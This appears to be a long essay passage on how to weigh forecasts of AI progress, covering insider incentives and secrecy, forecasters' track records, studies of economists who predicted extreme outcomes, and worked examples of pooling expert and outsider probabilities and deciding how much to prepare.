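People at AI companies have incentives to predict rapid progress. Many own shares that become more valuable if investors expect powerful AI soon. Predicting early dates also helps a company raise money for data centres and persuade talented researchers that no other job matters as much.

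The usual reply is to cite Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he could have lost about $2 million in shares by refusing, though he later confirmed that he had kept them. Someone who risks that much is probably sincere, not predicting early dates to push up the share price, but sincere people can be wrong, as the Extropians often were. Former employees may also acquire new incentives. Kokotajlo now leads an organisation known for early dates, and Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI.

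Incentives can also push a company to play down its progress. Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI staff signed an open letter in June 2024 arguing that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. A company that wants to avoid oversight may prefer not to publicize how fast its technology is advancing. Anthropic's August statement was literally consistent with its private estimate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The following month Amodei called on the industry to slow down, which someone interested only in hype would be unlikely to do, although a general slowdown would also restrain Anthropic's rivals.

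Secrecy is a harder problem because it stops other people from checking an insider's evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. That may well be true, but outside readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than what most insiders do, which is give a date and say they can't explain it.

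Colleagues also influence one another. Lifland recalls that his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected AI sooner. He had earlier assumed that people drawn to AI were biased towards early dates, and had adjusted for it. Laboratories probably attract such people even more strongly. If a hundred employees agree on 2028, they may all be relying on the same few reasons.

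*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several forecasters who changed their minds in November 2026, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also lists many who remained sceptical. Those who changed their minds because of METR's assessment were also relying on one investigation of one company, so if METR has misread the evidence, they will all be wrong for the same reason.

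### Forecasts that depend on politics

Cleo Nardo argued in December 2026 that forecasters with good records on AI are losing their "alpha", a term from finance for the ability to beat the market. They earned their reputations when the main question was how capable AI would become. Often they only had to extend a steady trend and believe the result, even when it sounded like science fiction. Nardo thinks politics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide what happens next, and that extending a trend won't show whether the United States and China will negotiate or whom voters will blame for lost jobs.

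The evidence comes from Kokotajlo's two scenarios. In the 2021 story, the technical claims mostly held up, but the predictions about propaganda, separate internets and political persuasion did not. The independent review of that story also found that the technical claims did better. *AI 2027* was roughly on track technically but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its laboratories. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

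Kokotajlo's record does not fit Nardo's division exactly. He foresaw a struggle over chips between the United States and China, which is geopolitics, and was right that AI would not yet have sped up economic growth. He was wrong about how quickly companies could build chip factories. It may be more accurate to say that he did well where one trend dominated and badly where many people and institutions had to respond to it.

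Nardo also points out that Kokotajlo told a single story in 2021, whereas *AI 2027* has two possible endings and wide ranges of dates, even though a team spent months on it and it looked less far ahead. Nardo attributes the difference to the difficulty of predicting politics. The change could also be an improvement, because a range is easier to score fairly than a story that the forecaster later says was only one possibility.

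Politics also affects the dates. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will automate research if nobody deliberately slows it down, and in the same article they call for companies to pause or slow development. If governments or companies did so and the date passed, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. Someone who wants to know when such AI will arrive also has to predict political decisions, and neither the forecasters nor their contacts at the laboratories have a strong record of doing that.

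### The forecasters of 2010

The early forecasters who predicted rapid progress had almost no private evidence. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all relied on published figures, and Legg had not yet co-founded DeepMind. No laboratory in 2010 had an unreleased system from which an employee could have learned much about AI in 2028, and seeing results a few months early would have made no difference to a forecast that far ahead.

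Kokotajlo in 2021 closely resembles them. He relied on public trends, took their implications seriously and disagreed with most experts. His success supports the idea that outsiders can sometimes forecast AI well, but it is not evidence that inside knowledge helps, because he had none.

A laboratory employee who says in late 2026 that AI will automate research within a year may already have seen evidence that covers much of that year. Legg had no such evidence for his eighteen-year forecast, but he published his reasons, and anyone in 2009 could examine them. The employee often can't publish their reasons, and also has more money at stake. But people will know by the end of 2027 whether the employee was right, whereas they had to wait nearly two decades to find out about Legg.

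## How far to discount a forecaster who disagrees with most experts

If human-level AI arrives around 2028, Legg's 2009 forecast will look impressive. But many people made forecasts in those years, and some would have been close by luck.

Suppose a 40-year span is divided into eight five-year windows, and 40 people each pick one at random. On average, five of them will be right, and those five could probably all give reasons for their choice afterwards, even though they had guessed.

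A correct forecast is some evidence of skill. Suppose 20% of forecasters are skilled and pick the right window half the time, while the rest guess and are right one time in eight. Out of 100 forecasters, 10 of the 20 skilled ones would be right, and so would 10 of the 80 guessers. One correct forecast therefore raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 20% to 50%, but their next forecast still has only about a 31% chance of being right.

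These figures depend on how common skill is. If only 2% of the people who publish dates are skilled, one correct forecast raises a forecaster's chance of being skilled to between 7 and 8%. Wrong forecasts lower that chance. Someone from the first group with one correct forecast and three wrong ones has about a 16% chance of being skilled, lower than before they made any forecasts.

After an event, journalists look for people who predicted it, so readers often hear only about the correct forecast. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated how this selection affects comparisons between forecasters. One simulated forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist", used the same information but always added a large fixed amount to the forecast. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51 and the good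 forecaster's was 0.64. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

The earlier list of ten AI forecasters reduces this problem, because it includes people for what they predicted and not for what happened.

### Economists who predicted extreme outcomes

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study how people in business make decisions, went further in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), arguing that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and real forecasts by economists.

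The real forecasts came from a Wall Street Journal survey that asked roughly 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, reports that Denrell and Fang used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. They compared how often each economist had correctly predicted extreme outcomes with how accurate that economist was overall.

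Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate in general. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) described the economist who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six in all. His forecasts missed by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the other economists. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first in the survey for 2005 after raising his forecasts of growth and inflation. He had visited a company that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough, and concluded that people must have money to spend. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

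NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who consider all the evidence seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare. Forecasters who overreact to one striking piece of evidence predict them often and are sometimes right.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two forecasters see the same clue about next year's inflation, and half of the variation in such clues is noise. The best forecast then moves only half as far from normal as the clue does. A careful forecaster makes that adjustment, but an overreacting one takes the clue at face value. Call inflation extreme if it is at least two standard deviations above normal, which happens in about 2% of years. If everything follows a bell curve:

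| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extreme years correctly predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of extreme predictions that come true | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error (careful forecaster = 1) | 1 | 2 |

Someone who counts only correct predictions of extreme years will prefer the forecaster who overreacts, but counting all of each forecaster's extreme predictions, including the wrong ones, reverses the ranking.

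The evidence from economists is limited. A critic at Daily Speculations, a website about financial markets, objects that three years of data is very little. The critic gives the correlation between predicting extremes and average error as 0.53, and suspects that the measure itself produces it, since people whose forecasts are often far from the average will naturally have larger errors. That is largely Denrell and Fang's own explanation, so it doesn't refute them, but it makes their result less surprising than it sounds. A correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation in error, so some economists could still be both bold and accurate.

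#### Whether the finding applies to AI

The early forecasters of human-level AI fit the pattern fairly well. Most of the dates on the list of ten have passed, and Kurzweil, whose date has not yet passed, got many of his other predictions wrong.

The pattern fits recent forecasts of AI benchmarks less well. An unexpected rise in inflation one year does little to predict whether next year's figure will also be unexpectedly high, but in AI, larger training runs and better methods kept producing results above most forecasts for several years. Someone who extended that trend could make a series of bold and accurate forecasts without overreacting. Kokotajlo's story of 2021 to 2026 also contained many checkable claims, and a good share of them held up.

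However, correct forecasts that all depend on one trend are weak evidence of general skill. If 20% of forecasters are skilled, as in the example above, three independent correct forecasts would raise the chance that a forecaster is skilled to 94%. If all three depend on the same trend, they are only slightly stronger evidence than one correct forecast, and the chance stays closer to 50%.

A forecaster who relies on one trend also risks missing the point where it ends. The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning in 2006 of the housing crash and recession that followed. In March 2009, still pessimistic, he predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but the market recovered and the index finished above 1,115. Similarly, a forecaster's correct predictions of rapid AI progress so far don't show whether they would notice a slowdown.

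### Four rules for using the record

A reader choosing between the experts and an outsider could follow the expert median, follow people whose past forecasts came true, adjust the expert median for past errors, or judge the argument and the trend directly.

#### Follow the expert median

The best argument for the median forecast is that individual mistakes tend to cancel out. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics to forecast how people would respond to 15 versions of an experiment on effort and pay. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Citations and academic rank did not predict who would be accurate, so a reader could not have done better by picking the most eminent expert.

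Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most experts share. If nearly all of them underestimate how quickly training runs will grow, their median will too. The median can also be too cautious. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that forecasters hold back because each knows they have only part of the evidence, so the combined forecast ends up too close to 50%. Correcting for this doesn't necessarily favour the outsider. If experts with different evidence give AI a 20% chance of reaching some milestone, the correction would lower the figure. The correction is also less relevant to AI researchers, because they mostly see the same published results.

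#### Follow past winners

Some people forecast better than others, and past accuracy helps identify them. DellaVigna and Pope found that measures of ability taken from people's own forecasts predicted accuracy, but academic rank did not. Superforecasters were similarly identified by their accuracy on many questions with clear answers.

Few AI forecasters have a track record long enough to help decide how far to discount their dissent. Those who do may have earned it by predicting a single trend, or by forecasting a different subject. The superforecasters had excellent records in geopolitics, but in 2022 they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the AI experts did.

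#### Correct the median for past errors

A reader can adjust the whole group's forecast rather than trust a single dissenter. If experts have repeatedly expected AI advances later than they came, it seems sensible to move their dates earlier.

A reader who tried to correct for bias in 2015 might have moved the dates in the wrong direction. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) judged that timeline forecasts were probably too early, by around two decades for groups who were especially likely to be optimistic. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median for people at the general AI conferences was 2040. Adding two decades gives 2060, which looks worse today than 2040. AI Impacts inferred the bias from who becomes an expert and which forecasts people publish, because hardly any of the forecasts had resolved and could be checked against outcomes. Today's evidence that the correction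 was a mistake is also indirect. It comes mostly from benchmarks and mathematics, and some physical tasks have taken AI longer than researchers expected.

The size of the correction is also uncertain. In 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, a wait of 24 years. If experts' dates tend to be five years too late, the corrected date is 2042, but if experts tend to expect twice the true wait, it is 2035. The experts may also have learned from their mistakes, in which case a correction based on their 2022 forecasts would be too large.

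One wrong forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster was biased. Denrell gives the example of people who thought the Beatles were unlikely to succeed, which was probably a sensible judgement on the evidence they had.

#### Judge the argument and the trend

A reader can also ignore reputations and examine the forecaster's reasons, which works even when the forecaster has no record. Cotra based her forecast of billion-dollar training runs on public information, and anyone could have checked how quickly spending was growing.

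It also takes a lot of time and some knowledge of the field. Muehlhauser guesses that a short study of AI in 1965 would have left him too optimistic, while a longer one would have made him a sceptic, so someone who stops early may reach the wrong conclusion. An argument can also be easy to follow and still wrong. The arithmetic in the Extropian letter about computers designing faster computers was correct, but the letter left out the time needed to build factories.

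None of the four is good enough alone. The expert median is a reasonable starting point, and a reader can then move it toward the outsider's forecast according to how much they trust the outsider.

### Combining the two forecasts

Suppose experts give an event a 20% chance by a certain year, and an outsider with inside knowledge gives it 70%. One common way to combine them uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and the outsider's are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. The reader takes the logarithm of each and calculates a weighted average:

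pooled log-odds = (1 − w) × ln(0.25) + w × ln(2.33)

Here w is the weight on the outsider, between 0 and 1. The two logarithms are −1.39 and 0.85, so a weight of one quarter gives:

0.75 × (−1.39) + 0.25 × 0.85 = −0.83

The probability for a log-odds value x is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is about 30% here. A weight of one half gives log-odds of −0.27, or a probability of about 43%.

| Weight on the outsider | Pooled probability |
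|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1/10 | 24% |
| 1/4 | 30% |
| 1/2 | 43% |
| 3/4 | 57% |
| 1 | 70% |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that log-odds measure the strength of evidence, which makes them useful here. The outsider's odds are about 9.3 times the experts' odds, so the outsider is in effect claiming to have evidence strong enough to multiply the experts' odds by 9.3. A reader who gives the outsider a weight of one half accepts half of that evidence on the logarithmic scale and multiplies the experts' odds by about 3.1. With a weight of one quarter, the multiplier is about 1.7.

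If the outsider knows everything the experts know, has extra information and interprets it all correctly, the right weight is 1 and the reader should believe the outsider's 70%. A lower weight allows for the possibility that the outsider has overstated the evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that if a source exaggerates its log-odds by some factor, dividing by that factor corrects the error exactly. If the same correction is applied to the gap between the outsider and the experts, the right weight is one half for an outsider who claims twice the evidence they have, and one quarter for an outsider who claims four times the evidence they have.

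In practice, no single weight will be exactly right. Tammet and colleagues also simulated two sources that shared some but not all of their evidence, much as AI experts and laboratory employees do. Even the best fixed weight left some error, because the correct adjustment depended on which evidence each source had in each case.

#### Averaging the probabilities instead

A simpler method is to average the probabilities themselves. That gives 32.5% with a weight of one quarter and 45% with one half, so the choice of method hardly matters here. It matters much more when one side is nearly certain. If the experts said 1% and the outsider 70%, equal weights would give about 13% using log-odds and 35.5% using probabilities.

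*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities when one expert is right, the others add nothing useful and the reader can't tell which expert is right. That could describe an AI insider who has either seen a real breakthrough or misunderstood an ordinary result. The essay also shows that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. Averaging their log-odds gives every outcome about 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%.

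Readers of the essay replied that averaging log-odds had done better on real forecasting questions at Metaculus. It also did better when one of them simulated experts who had followed the same events for different lengths of time. Averaging log-odds therefore seems to suit an outsider who knows more than the experts about the same developments. For dates, a reader can avoid the problem of totals by using one fixed weight to combine the chances of arrival *by* 2027, *by* 2028 and so on, instead of the chances for each separate year.

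### How one surprise can count twice

Moving the expert median earlier and giving more weight to forecasters who were right before can both be reasonable, but the same evidence often supports both. When AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, most forecasters turned out to have expected too little, and those who had expected more looked skilled. A reader who uses that result both to move the expert median earlier and to give a dissenting forecaster more weight counts it twice.

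Suppose a reader gives the experts' forecast of 20% a weight of three quarters and the outsider's forecast of 60% a weight of one quarter, for a combined forecast of 30%. After a surprising result, the reader could double the experts' odds, which would raise the experts' forecast to 33%, or increase the outsider's weight to one half.

| Response to the surprise | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
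| Correct the experts' forecast | 42% |
| Give the outsider more weight | 43% |
| Do both | 52% |

Either change alone raises the answer by about 12 or 13 points, and both together raise it by about 22. The experts may also have changed their forecast after seeing the result, in which case the reader risks counting that result a third time.

The reader can avoid the problem by using different evidence for each change. Benchmark results could determine how much to correct the experts' forecast, while the outsider's record on revenue, chip supplies or politics could determine how much weight to give the outsider. If nearly all the evidence comes from benchmarks, the reader should make only one of the changes or make both smaller.

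### What should change the weight

A scored record of many forecasts is the best reason to give an outsider more weight. Suppose a reader would give a weight of one half to a forecaster known to be skilled and no weight to a guesser. If 20% of outsiders are skilled, an outsider with no record gets a weight of about one tenth, and the combined forecast is 24%. One correct forecast raises the chance that the outsider is skilled to 50%, the weight to one quarter and the combined forecast to 30%. A second, independent correct forecast raises the chance to 80% and the combined forecast to about 38%. These figures assume that the reader also sees the outsider's failed forecasts.

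A reader who has checked an argument no longer has to trust the person who made it. Suppose the outsider's 70% relies partly on a public trend that the experts overlooked. If the trend holds up, the reader might raise the starting figure from 20% to 35%. The weight given to the outsider should then reflect only what the reader couldn't check, such as unpublished results. A weight of one quarter would move the estimate a quarter of the way from 35% to 70%, to about 44%. If the trend turns out to be wrong, the starting figure should stay at 20% and the outsider's weight should fall. When an employee can't reveal the evidence, an independent evaluator who has seen it can do some of the checking for the reader.

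A financial stake should usually lower the weight given to an outsider's forecast, particularly if the outsider profits from being believed. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises work showing that competing forecasters have reason to state exaggerated probabilities, and suggests moving their figures towards 50%. A lower weight instead moves the outsider's figure towards the experts' forecast, which makes more sense because 50% isn't a neutral forecast for every AI milestone. If a reader thinks that owning company shares has led the outsider to overstate the evidence by a factor of two, a weight of one half should become one quarter.

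Some stakes make a forecaster more credible. A forecaster who has made a large public bet loses money by being wrong, whatever other people believe. An employee who says that AI is advancing more slowly than their company claims is speaking against their own financial interest. A stake matters much less once other people have checked the evidence.

How much weight a forecast deserves can depend as much on the kind of claim as on the person making it. Someone inside a laboratory may deserve a weight of three quarters on whether a nearly finished model will pass a benchmark next month, but very little on whether Congress will pass a law about the model. Many AI forecasts combine both kinds of claim, and it helps to weigh them separately.

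Suppose the 20% and the 70% are forecasts that most companies will use AI for a certain job by 2030. The experts think there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to do the job, and a 50% chance that companies will adopt it if so. The outsider puts these chances at 87.5% and 80%. Because the outsider has inside knowledge of the technology but is not an authority on employers, a reader might give their view a weight of one half on the technology and only one eighth on adoption. The combined figures are about 68% and 54%, and multiplying them gives 37%.

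### Deciding how much to prepare

A forecast that is unlikely to come true can still deserve a lot of preparation. Tammet and colleagues describe a standard rule for such decisions. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds C/L.

Suppose a government expects that rapid automation of office work would cause $20 billion of avoidable harm to its economy. It is considering three plans, each of which would prevent all of that harm but must start at a different time, with a different cost:

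| Cost of the plan | Probability needed | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10% | Yes, even on the experts' 20% |
| $7 billion | 35% | Yes at 43%, no at 30% |
| $15 billion | 75% | No, even on the outsider's 70% |

The $7 billion plan is the only one for which the government has to decide how far to discount the outsider, because the experts' forecast and the outsider's lead to the same decision on the other two.

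Real plans rarely prevent all the harm. If the cheapest one prevented only half, it would need a probability of more than 20%, and the experts' forecast would no longer clearly justify it. Waiting can also be sensible if better evidence will arrive soon and the plan would still work after a delay. And a government with a limited budget has to compare each plan with other uses of the money as well as with doing nothing.

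The rule also means that a poor forecaster can give useful warnings. In the inflation example, only 18% of the overreacting forecaster's extreme predictions came true, but that is about eight times the usual rate of 2%. A precaution that costs 10% of the loss it would prevent is therefore worth taking when this forecaster predicts an extreme year. A careful forecaster could give the same warning by stating the probability of an extreme year along with the most likely figure. Without that probability, someone who listened only to the careful forecaster would get no warning of most extreme years.

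The size of the possible loss affects how much to prepare, but it isn't evidence that the event will happen. A reader who raises a 20% forecast to 50% because the consequences would be terrible, and then weighs those consequences again when deciding how much to prepare, has counted them twice. A funder such as Open Philanthropy can spend heavily on preparation without accepting the outsider's forecast.
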